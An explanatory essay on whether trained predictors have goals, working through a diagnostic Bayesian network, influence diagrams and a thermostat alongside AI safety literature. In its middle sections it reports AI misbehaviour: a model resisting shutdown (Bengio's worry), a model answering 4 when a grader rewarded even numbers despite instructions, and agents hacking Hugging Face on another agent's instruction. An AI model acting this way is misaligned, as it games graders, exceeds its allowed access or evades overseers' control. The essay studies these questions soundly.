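# Do AI systems trained only to compute answers have goals?

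## The claim and what counts as having a goal

Many AI systems take an input and compute an answer. A spam filter takes an email and returns the probability that it is junk, and a translation program takes a French sentence and returns an English one. Engineers build most such systems by machine learning, which means they adjust a large set of numbers inside the program until its answers fit a body of examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a system can have a goal of its own. A goal here means an outcome that the system itself pursues, so that one can judge its outputs by whether they help bring that outcome about.

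The simplest answer is that a system trained only to compute answers cannot have goals. A trained statistical model takes in evidence, performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and outputs a number, and nothing in that process aims at anything. A Bayesian network, for example, is a graph of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. Running the network means using those tables to compute the probability of one variable given others. On this view, the only goals involved belong to people, such as a doctor who consults the network to help cure a patient or a programmer who built it to help doctors.

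### Who makes the claim, and how far they take it

The question matters in AI safety because goals could make an AI system harder to control. In *AI Scientists* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worried that once an AI system can plan and act towards goals, those goals may come to include its own preservation, and that it may then resist people who want to switch it off. As an alternative, he proposed a neural network that generates theories to explain observational data, favours each theory according to its probability given the data, and never acts in the world. He called it the AI Scientist and wrote that it "has no goal and it does not plan".

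That claim is narrower than it may look. Bengio paired the AI Scientist with another network that learns to answer questions, which he named the AI Agent because a user can ask it how to achieve something and then act on the reply. So even here, a system that only answers questions is uncomfortably close to one that acts. In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that he had since begun to design an agent around such a predictor. But Fornasiere, Richardson and other colleagues of his at the research organisation LawZero still describe the aim as a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own".

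Others extend the denial to nearly all current AI. Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) argues that people generalize from a biased sample. Every intelligence they have met evolved biologically, so they expect any intelligence to have an animal's wants. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), thinks the word "goal" covers two different concepts: the drives of evolved creatures, which hold across contexts and come with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, which come with neither. Boudry adds that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a system that waits for a request might still pursue something once the request arrives. His distinction also allows that digital systems have goals in a thin sense, and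 denies them only the kind that evolved creatures have.

The most sweeping version of the claim is in an older post, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University. It denies goals even to a chess program, arguing that people define the game and the possible moves and write the procedure that searches for good ones, so the program "has no goals: we have". On this account, replacing hand-written rules with a neural network still doesn't give the program goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) argues similarly that even when systems learn from reward, exploring and adjusting as they go, humans still set their goals from outside.

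This argument may rule out too much, because animals did not choose hunger either. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* classes an animal's innate drives as goals imposed on it, from which the animal derives its other motives, and gives the same status to the tasks that users type into Wang's own reasoning program. If an outside origin disqualifies the program's goals, it seems to disqualify the animal's too. A defender of the argument needs another difference between the two. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) offers one: an organism builds and maintains its own body, and its drive to survive grows out of that process, whereas training only alters stored numbers on existing hardware. That difference may be real, but relying on it changes the argument from one about who set the goal to one about what kind of thing has it.

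The Utrecht post also concedes that talk of a program's goals is useful to designers, though probably not true. The mathematician Lionel Levine takes that usefulness more seriously in *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026). He calls denying that programs have goals an "old reflex" and accepts it for calculators and for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. But for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, he thinks it is increasingly useful to adopt the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Levine notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents began hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, not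 a human, gave them that goal.

The flight example mostly shows how people talk. The hacking example is stronger evidence against the idea that the goal must belong to the human operator, although a sceptic can still reply that the agents received the goal as an instruction, much as a calculator receives a sum.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, says that a language model just out of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next fragment of a text, has no particular goal "other than perhaps predicting the next token when prompted". It says an agent made from that model is "surely best described as having its own goals". Most of the dispute is about whether predicting the next token counts as having a goal.

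### What training does

Of the several kinds of training that machine learning researchers distinguish, two matter most here. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, takes his definitions of them from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In supervised learning, the trainers start with pairs of inputs and correct outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where some unknown function f produced each y from its x. They want to find a function h that approximates f. For an image classifier, x is a photograph and y is its correct label. The classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to make that label slightly more probable.

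The feedback here is the correct answer to the question just asked, and the classifier's answer doesn't affect which question comes next. If it mistakes a panda for a bear, it still gets the same next photograph.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies correct answers. The system observes a state, chooses an action, receives a number as its reward, and finds itself in a new state that depends partly on what it did. The task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, that total is

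R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An action that earns no reward now can still be the best one, because it may lead to a state where the system can get large rewards. Butlin argues that sensitivity to these later effects makes a system an agent.

The training objective is the quantity that training improves. In reinforcement learning, it is the expected total reward. For a classifier, it is usually the average of a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the average penalty, and moves the weight slightly that way. After training, engineers typically freeze the weights and use the classifier. They no longer need to compute the penalty, and for a new photograph they usually cannot, because they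 have no correct label.

### Purpose, function and goal

Suppose rangers in a wildlife park use a classifier to label photographs from their cameras. Someone who says "its goal is to classify images" could mean three things.

The remark could be about the designer's purpose. The rangers want to know how many deer they have, and an engineer wrote the software to help them. This purpose is a fact about the people. If the rangers lost interest in deer, the purpose would disappear without any change to the software.

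Or the remark could be about the device's function, meaning what it is for, given how it was designed or selected. A function sets a standard of success. Butlin contrasts a heart, which can do its job well or badly, with a glacier, which isn't supposed to do anything. Yet a heart is not an agent and pursues no goal. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), gives the example of a knife, which has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. We can likewise say that a classifier that labels deer as rocks is malfunctioning without supposing that it wanted to do better.

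Finally, the remark could mean that the classifier itself pursues correct labels, which is a much stronger claim. A classifier with this goal would have a reason to request a sharper photograph if it could, whereas one that merely had the function of labelling would not. Most classifiers have no such option, so watching one work will not show which kind it is.

Not all philosophers keep function and goal this separate. Tugby defends a theory on which a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of some larger system, as the bending metal strip in a thermostat does by gauging the temperature. On that theory, the classifier's function requires a goal, but the goal could belong to the whole arrangement of rangers, cameras and software. Tugby counts thermostats and perhaps houseplants as goal-directed, though he does not think that everything goal-directed is a purposeful agent. Butlin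 uses a stricter standard that ties having a goal to being an agent.

Much of the argument over AI goals shifts between these meanings. The Utrecht post concludes that the program has no goal because the purpose belongs to its makers, which follows only if a program can't have its own goal while its makers also have a purpose for it. Someone can just as easily make the opposite mistake by noticing that a classifier has a standard of success and inferring that it is trying to meet that standard.

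### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

The fact that training reduces a model's error does not show that the model pursues low error, because selecting for a quantity does not in general produce something that pursues it. Evolution selected animals for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, but it produced animals that want food, sex and company, not animals that set out to maximise their fitness. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, argued against the equivalent inference about reward in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022).

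Turner also explains why. Suppose an agent earns reward only when it reaches a goal square, which is the only red object around. Training then equally favours agents that seek reward, the square or red things, because they all behave alike during training. In his account, reward is a signal that reshapes the network, and the network need not end up seeking it. He thinks something similar is true of the error signal in other kinds of training.

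*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known failures in which a system learned something other than what was intended. One agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A classifier meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. These failures show that we can't infer a system's goal from its training objective, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the same warning about its own description of reward-trained agents. They don't show that the systems had no goals. The running agent might have had the goal of getting to the right, or it might have had only a habit.

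Training can also make a language model more likely to do whatever it believes the grader scoring its answers will reward. Højmark and colleagues took saved copies of a model from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run at OpenAI and trained two versions of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, that preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the two versions' behaviour measures how closely the model follows the grader. That difference tended to grow over the original training run, but stayed near zero in comparisons that left out the grader. In a separate evaluation, a model from late in training was told to produce a random odd number, but answered 4 when a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded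 even numbers.

Turner, too, has partly changed his mind. In a 2025 note on his essay, he wrote that he had not understood how learning from human text could give a model thoughts about reward early enough for later training to strengthen them. Whether a particular model pursues its training objective therefore has to be tested by experiment. The experiment is harder to devise for an image classifier, because the classifier cannot read documents about its grader.

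### Five tests

Behaviour alone also can't settle whether a system has a goal, because goals are so easy to attribute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. By that standard, a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour. A function that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. The paper concludes that separating meaningful goals from empty ones requires some extra principle, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

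Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a model's internal states both depend on prior assumptions about what a goal is, so neither approach gives an objective measure. In *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky called it futile to ask whether a machine "really" wants something.

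Still, some principles have better reasons behind them than others. Five recur in the literature:

- A system has a goal if it corrects itself, so that when something pushes it off course its outputs change in a way that brings the outcome back within reach.
- A system has a goal if treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires is the best available way to predict what it will do.
- A system has a goal if learning or evolution shaped its behaviour because of the consequences which that behaviour had.
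- A system has a goal if it contains a representation of the outcome that guides its outputs, as Minsky would want to find something like an image or description of a tower inside a program before agreeing that it wanted to build one.
- A system has a goal only if it is a living being with a stake in its own survival.

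## A Bayesian network that diagnoses a disease

A small Bayesian network is a good first case because all of its numbers fit on a page, so anyone who thinks it contains a goal should be able to point to that goal. The two variables in this network are whether a patient has a certain disease and whether a blood test comes back positive. An arrow runs from the disease to the test result because having the disease changes the chance of a positive result.

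### How the network learns and answers

Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. Of these, 100 had the disease, and 90 of the 100 had tested positive. Of the 9,900 healthy patients, 495 had also tested positive. Training the network means counting these records and dividing (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(disease) = 100 / 10,000 = 1%

P(positive | disease) = 90 / 100 = 90%

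P(positive | healthy) = 495 / 9,900 = 5%

When a new patient tests positive, there are two ways this could have happened, and the network computes the probability of each:

disease and positive: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090

healthy and positive: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

The probability of disease is the first number divided by the total, 0.0090 / 0.0585, or about 15.4%. This is low, even though the test detects 90% of cases, because healthy people outnumber sick people by so much that most positive results are false alarms. After a negative test the probability is about 0.1%, and without a test result it is 1%.

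Counting may seem too simple to call training, but it gives the same result as minimising the −log p penalty. If θ is the network's probability of disease before any test, the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the hospital's 10,000 diagnoses is

100 log θ + 9,900 log(1 − θ)

This quantity, the log likelihood, is highest where 100/θ = 9,900/(1 − θ), which is at θ = 0.01.

Nothing in these tables ranks one outcome above another. If an engineer swapped the labels "disease" and "healthy" throughout the program, it would compute the same numbers under the swapped names. The variable could just as well be pregnancy, which some patients hope for and others dread.

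### Giving the disease double weight

Now suppose the engineer makes each sick patient count twice in training. The log likelihood becomes 200 log θ + 9,900 log(1 − θ), and the best θ rises to 200/10,100, or about 1.98%. The other two tables stay as they were, because 180 out of 200 is still 90%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains why: a Bayesian classifier learns a separate model of each class, so changing how often a class appears in training changes only its base rate. A positive test now gives

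(0.0198 × 0.90) / (0.0198 × 0.90 + 0.9802 × 0.05) ≈ 26.7%

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use such a pair of classifiers to explain what they mean by a goal. They treat goal-directedness as one part of agency, along with intelligence and the range of available actions. A system is goal-directed, in their account, if, other things being equal, it favours one result in its surroundings over another and so "breaks an a priori symmetry" between them. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on plain log likelihood doesn't qualify, but they think one that artificially puts double weight on one class does have a preference.

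They regard log likelihood as neutral because it is "a natural consequence of making observations", and they cite Richardson's *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022). Richardson considers someone who believes that a variable follows a distribution p and also that it has the value x. These beliefs conflict, and the less probable p makes x, the worse the conflict is. Richardson proves that, on a general measure of inconsistency between probabilistic beliefs, the size of the conflict is exactly −log p(x). The penalty therefore follows from comparing a model with data, without anyone having to decide that some errors are worse than others.

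Somebody has to choose which class gets double weight, because nothing in the records favours either one. If the engineer had doubled the healthy class, the network's probability of disease after a positive test would have been 8.3%. This fits another remark by Bengio and colleagues, that having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its negation.

The biased estimate may be a mistaken belief rather than a preference. A second hospital, in a town where 1.98% of patients have the disease, would get the same three tables by counting its patients without weighting them. The two networks would be identical, so if a preference is something in the network itself, either both have one or neither does. Richardson's analysis supports this reading by showing that someone who trains on log likelihood implicitly treats the training data as the true distribution. Doubling the weight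 of the sick patients therefore amounts to believing that 1.98% of patients have the disease, which is about twice the true rate at the first hospital but correct at the second.

In a related experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers failed, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart this way. A better classifier might have succeeded on their networks, but no inspection could tell the two hospitals' networks apart, because they are identical.

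A defender of the definition could reply that the preference is relative to the data. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) repeats the definition and adds that a language model trained to model human text is not goal-directed "relative to its training corpus". On this reading, a network has a preference by comparison with something outside it, as a clock is fast by comparison with the correct time. This is coherent, but it counts every systematic error as a preference, including accidental ones. If the first hospital had lost half of its healthy patients' files in a flood, plain counting would have produced essentially the same network as doubling the weight did, and it would be odd to think that the flood gave the network a preference.

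Medical researchers often reweight classes without meaning to express any preference, because they believe models learn poorly when one outcome is rare. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested the practice in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 2,695 patients in their training data, 518 had malignant tumours, so balancing the classes gave each malignant case about 4.2 times the weight of a benign one. In the small network, doubling the weight doubled the odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of health), from 2:11 to 4:11. By the same reasoning, balancing should multiply the estimated odds of malignancy by about 4.2. The overestimates they reported work out at between 3.7 and 4.5 times.

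Balancing hardly affected how well the models ranked patients by risk. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing made the estimated risks less accurate and did not improve the ranking.

The reweighting only doubles the odds, so a doctor who knows about it can halve them and recover the original 15.4%. The extra weight acts like a preference about errors only when a fixed rule turns the estimate into a decision, and the network does not contain such a rule. Suppose a separate program refers every patient whose estimate exceeds 50%. Doubling the weight of the disease then has the same effect as keeping the original estimate and lowering the cut-off to one third. Someone who thought a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm would choose that cut-off. Elkan proves a general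 version of this equivalence.

Bengio and colleagues also require a persistent state that keeps track of the goal "so as to pursue it". The base-rate table stores the effect of the double weight, but nothing uses the table to pursue anything. If the doctors noticed the inflated estimates and started to discount them, a system that preferred more patients to be referred would have a reason to inflate its estimates further, but this one would keep returning 26.7%. The definition is useful as a warning that arbitrary training choices can tilt a model's outputs in ways that matter, but it seems too generous to the reweighted classifier as an account of what it takes to have a goal.

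### Adding a decision and its costs

A network can also include preferences explicitly. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) describes an influence diagram as a Bayesian network with added decision nodes, which list the available options, and a value node, which scores the results. In the hospital's diagram, the decision is whether to treat. The value node scores leaving a sick patient untreated at −10, treating a healthy one at −1, and the other two combinations at 0.

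If p is the probability of disease, treating has an expected loss of 1 − p and not treating has an expected loss of 10p. Treatment is therefore better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%, which means accepting up to ten unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. For the patient with a positive test, the expected loss is 0.85 with treatment and 1.54 without, so the diagram's output is to treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

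In this diagram the symmetry is broken, because swapping the labels "disease" and "healthy" in the penalty table would change the advice. An engineer can also change which action the diagram ranks as better without changing its estimate of the probability of disease. Halving the penalty for a missed case to 5 would raise the cut-off to 1/6 and reverse the recommendation, while the probability of disease would stay at 15.4%.

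The reweighted network mixes the probability of disease with the cost of missing it, which can do harm. If the doctors applied their costs of 10 and 1 to its inflated estimates, they would count the importance of the disease twice and act as though a missed case cost 20. In the ovarian cancer study, doctors who used a cut-off of 30% or higher with the models trained on balanced data would have done worse than if they had treated nobody, on a measure that weighs needed treatments against unnecessary ones. Elkan advises training on the data as they are and bringing in the costs when making the decision.

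The influence diagram is a better candidate for having a goal than the plain network because it ranks outcomes and selects the option with the best expected result. The doctors supplied the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a goal, just as an animal can have goals even though evolution gave it hunger. A better reason for doubt is that the program stops once it produces a recommendation, and does nothing if a nurse loses the printout.

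Cooper's paper also shows how to express the value node as probabilities. It rescales the scores so that the worst result becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, then treats each rescaled score as the probability of a new yes-or-no variable, which we can call "success". In the hospital's case, success has probability 0 when a sick patient goes untreated, 0.9 when a healthy patient gets the treatment, and 1 otherwise. After a positive test, an ordinary Bayesian network gives success a probability of 0.915 with treatment and 0.846 without. Picking the option with the higher probability always gives the same recommendation as the influence diagram.

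The file now contains only probability tables, and one of them expresses what the doctors care about. It looks like the others, but nobody could have obtained it by counting patients.

### Asking which treatment goes with recovery

A network without any such table can also produce a recommendation. Suppose the engineer removes the table of costs and adds two variables, the treatment and whether the patient is well a month later. I will call the second variable recovery, even for people who were never ill. The data come from a trial in which a coin toss decided who received the treatment. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 80% among sick patients and lowers it from 100% to 95% among healthy ones.

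Someone can now ask the network an ordinary question about probability. Given that a patient tested positive and recovered, how likely is it that the patient received the treatment? There are four possibilities:

| Patient | Treatment | Probability after a positive test | Chance of recovery | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | Yes | 0.077 | 0.80 | 0.062 |
| Sick | No | 0.077 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
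| Healthy | Yes | 0.423 | 0.95 | 0.402 |
| Healthy | No | 0.423 | 1.00 | 0.423 |

The two rows with treatment account for about 0.463 of a total of 0.902, so the probability of treatment given recovery is 51.4%. A doctor who wants the patient to recover can read this as a recommendation to treat.

Researchers call this planning as inference. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables and computes the probability of each, given that the system reaches a goal state within a certain number of steps. *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (Verma and Rao, 2005) likewise infers a sequence of actions from a starting state and a desired final state. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) connects reinforcement learning to the same idea, so methods for approximating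 probabilities also apply to choosing actions.

The goal comes from the question. If someone asks which treatment goes with failing to recover, the same tables give "no treatment" a probability of 62.7%. A person who wanted patients to stay ill could use these tables just as well as the doctor can.

The quality of the advice depends on which probability is computed. Cooper's method computes the probability of success given each decision, which here means comparing a recovery rate of 92.7% with treatment to one of 87.7% without. Attias's method computes the probability of each decision given success, which also depends on how often doctors make each decision. Both methods favor treatment in this example because a coin toss assigned it. Suppose instead that the records came from ordinary practice, in which doctors gave the treatment to a random 10% of patients with a positive test. Only 10.5%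 of those who recovered would have received it, so Attias's method would strongly favor no treatment, even though treatment would still raise the chance of recovery by five percentage points.

Asking for the single most likely combination of condition and treatment can also lead to bad advice. The largest product in the table belongs to the healthy patient who received no treatment, so the advice would be not to treat, which assumes the patient was lucky enough to be healthy. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compared the calculations that researchers have called planning as inference and found that the earlier ones are adequate only where chance plays little part. They argue that planning is a distinct kind of inference, which involves looking for the best policy.

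A policy matters because it lets the action depend on what has happened so far. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) discusses delivering a box to Paris by truck, and notes that a fixed list of actions is not the best kind of plan when the results of actions are uncertain. In the hospital, treating nobody gives an overall recovery rate of 99.2%, treating everybody gives 94.9%, and treating only those who test positive gives 99.5%.

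So far a person has chosen the question and acted on the answer. A program could do both by querying the network about recovery for every new patient and releasing the drug whenever the answer favoured it. The network would perform the same multiplications whether its result went to a doctor or to this program. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn even their proposed predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later formal argument for the same kind of system, also allows that the predictor could become part of an agentic system. Someone who thinks the network has no goal can accept this, because the larger system can have a goal that the network lacks.

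### Whether minimising something is pursuing it

There is another place to look for a goal, which is the algorithm that computes the answers. Exact calculation in large networks can take impractically long, so programs often approximate. One common method starts with a guess and improves it step by step by lowering a score. For the patient with a positive test, let q be the guessed probability of disease. The score is

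F(q) = q log(q / 0.0090) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.0495)

At q = 0.5, the score F is 3.17. It falls to its lowest value, 2.84, at q = 0.154, the answer the network reached earlier by division. Because the algorithm keeps changing q until F can go no lower, it might seem to pursue a low F.

If computing an answer by minimisation gave the network a goal, whether it had one would depend on which method the engineer used, although both methods give every patient the same number. Richardson points out that the distribution a Bayesian network describes is the only one that minimises two particular scores at once. *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning* explains more generally that once costs are identified with negative log probabilities, optimisation methods can solve inference problems and inference methods can solve optimisation problems. If being describable as minimisation were enough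 for a goal, even dividing 6 by 2 would have one, because 3 is the value of x that makes (2x − 6)² smallest.

Unlike division, the step-by-step method can correct itself. If a glitch changed q to 0.9 halfway through, the algorithm would bring it back to 0.154. But this only restores a number in the computer's memory. Bengio and colleagues' definition is about preferring one outcome in the environment to another, and the algorithm would settle on 0.154 regardless of what happened to the patient.

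Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that all the usual kinds of inference, including planning, can be written as maximising the sum of two terms. The first combines the model's probabilities with a reward for outcomes that somebody wants, and the second measures uncertainty. The kinds of inference differ only in how they weight the uncertainty. Without the reward, the algorithm would still maximise something, but no outcome would count as better than any other, so if the planning version has a goal, it is in the reward.

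### Whether the network aims at accuracy

A critic could accept all this and still argue that the plain network has one goal, which is to give correct probabilities. Training made its probabilities more accurate, and people rightly call a wrong probability a mistake.

Accuracy is the network's function, as cutting is a knife's, but after training the network does nothing to become or stay accurate. Suppose an epidemic raises the prevalence of the disease from 1% to 5%. The correct answer after a positive test is now 48.6%, but the network still returns 15.4%. It has no way to ask for recent records. If a patient's test result is missing, it returns 1% and does not order a test. Fornasiere and colleagues describe their proposed predictor in similar terms. Given two theories that fit all past observations equally well, it would average over them, with no drive to find an experiment that could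 distinguish them.

Bengio and colleagues worry that an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. A diagnostic system with that objective might favour the treatment that made patients' outcomes easiest to predict, even if fewer patients recovered. The network in this example cannot follow such a strategy, because it was fitted to past records and its calculation does not compare the effects of its answers.

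The reply is less convincing if the hospital lets the program keep counting after training. As doctors confirm new diagnoses, the program adds them to its totals, perhaps giving recent cases more weight so that it adapts quickly. In an epidemic its estimates would go wrong for a while and then recover. The program would be correcting itself, and this time it would be correcting how well its estimates match the actual patients. This self-correction is very limited, because the program has only one way to do it and would not try another if the laboratory stopped sending confirmed diagnoses. But a thermostat also has only one way to correct the temperature, so anyone who thinks a thermostat has a goal will find it hard to explain why the counting program does not.

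## A thermostat and a bacterium

The claim that a thermostat has a goal grew out of work on a prediction machine. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device did not succeed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between its current state and a target.

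With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this into a general account. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admit that this is vague, and offer a more exact notion of behaviour that depends, moment by moment, on how far the object still is from the goal. A torpedo that steers itself towards its target behaves like this, and they call it "intrinsically purposeful". A clock is not intrinsically purposeful, although its maker built it for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final condition. Neither is a gun, because people can just as easily fire it at random.

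### What the thermostat does that the network does not

Suppose it is 5° outside, and a room loses 0.2° an hour for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors. At 20° it loses 3° an hour. The heater adds 6° an hour while it is on, so an engineer could keep the room near 20° with a timer that runs the heater for half of every hour.

Now the outdoor temperature falls to 0°. The timer still runs the heater half the time, which adds 3° an hour on average, and the room cools until it loses heat at the same rate. That happens when 0.2 × T = 3, so the room ends up at 15°.

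A thermostat set to 20° measures the room's temperature, turns the heater on when the room is a degree too cold, and turns it off when the room is a degree too warm. On the colder night the room cools faster, so the thermostat turns the heater on sooner each time. The heater runs two thirds of the time, and the room stays near 20°. The thermostat has no information about the weather. It only measures the room's temperature, which its own switching changes. When it is colder than −10° outside, the thermostat fails to keep the room near 20° because the heater cannot keep up even when it runs constantly.

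The diagnostic network is more like the timer. It takes in a test result and returns 15.4%, and nothing that happens to the patient afterwards affects it. According to a footnote in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), negative feedback occurs when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. The network's answers have no such effects on it.

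The program that kept counting patients after training is a harder case. If it gives recent patients more weight, its estimate θ of how common the disease is changes after each diagnosis like this:

new θ = θ + 0.01 × (x − θ)

Here x is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. The term in brackets is an error, and the program corrects a small part of it after each patient. If the disease suddenly became more common, the gap between the estimate and the true rate would halve, on average, about every 69 patients.

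This resembles a thermostat, but the correction takes place entirely inside the program, whereas a thermostat changes the temperature of the room. The program changes θ to fit the patients, and the next diagnosis doesn't depend on θ. Rosenblueth and colleagues define an object's output as a change it produces in its surroundings, so on their account someone can consistently say that the thermostat has a goal and the counting program does not. The torpedo also adjusts itself to fit something else, but it does so by steering to change its position, which is a fact about the world outside its control system.

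### A torpedo with no target

Suppose a submarine crew acts on a false report and fires a torpedo into an empty sea. The torpedo steers by engine noise and circles without detecting any. On the 1943 definition, it has no goal because there is no ship for it to reach, although an identical torpedo fired at a real ship would have a goal.

The same problem arises for animals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. We want to say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching fits equally well with the hypothesis that it is waiting for a bird. A machine can also have a real target and always miss it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe machines that correct too strongly, overshooting in one direction and then further in the other. They compare this to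 the way patients with brain damage in the cerebellum swing their hands more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

The usual reply is that a goal depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, and if a ship had been there, the torpedo would have turned towards it. Tugby thinks that the obvious versions of this reply either face counterexamples or become empty. Suppose a fault cuts the torpedo's steering whenever a ship comes within range. The torpedo would then never pursue a ship, yet it seems more natural to say that the fault frustrates its goal than that the fault removes it. Adding that the torpedo would pursue a ship unless something interfered makes the reply empty, because a brick would also pursue ships if we count its lack of an engine as interference. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness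 may instead be a real property of certain complex systems, and that we can't fully translate this property into statements about what they would do.

Engineers can find out what guides the torpedo more easily than zoologists can find out what guides the cat, because they can open the torpedo and see which signal controls the rudder. They would find that it steers towards engine noise and would chase a noisy decoy as readily as a ship. So if the torpedo has a goal, it differs slightly from the one its designers had in mind. Tugby reports a similar observation by Rosenblueth and Wiener, that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people without its designer intending it. This is a problem for the view that a machine's goal is just its designer's purpose.

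### A marble in a bowl

The feedback account also seems to attribute goals to too many things. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. The marble reaches the same state from many starting points and compensates for disturbances, which are the two usual signs of a goal. The room with the timer shows both signs as well. If someone opens a window for ten minutes and then closes it, the room will drift back to its old temperature even though nothing measures the temperature.

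In the 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues give a partial answer by counting behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the marble, whose energy comes from whoever pushed it, but not the heater on a timer.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude cases like the pendulum by requiring a more complicated structure, and Bedau responds to each requirement with a modified pendulum that meets it. If a goal requires two independent variables, we can hang the pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If it requires two separate forces that restore the resting position, we can use a steel weight and put a magnet underneath. Neither change seems to give the pendulum a goal.

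Nagel later proposed that the correction must come from how the system is put together, not from laws of nature alone. His example was James Watt's governor for steam engines. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes two metal balls that spin on a shaft and swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. If you disconnect the governor, nothing corrects the speed. Bedau replies that if you smash the bowl, nothing returns the marble either. He also doubts that more complexity would help, and as an example imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

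Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone. If an animal had a similar organ for keeping its balance, or a person used the marble and bowl to check whether a surface was steady, the same movements would be part of a goal-directed system. On this view, a thermostat is goal-directed because the people in the house benefit from the warmth. The diagnostic network would also count as part of a larger goal-directed system that includes the doctor, much as the rangers' classifier did on Tugby's theory of functions.

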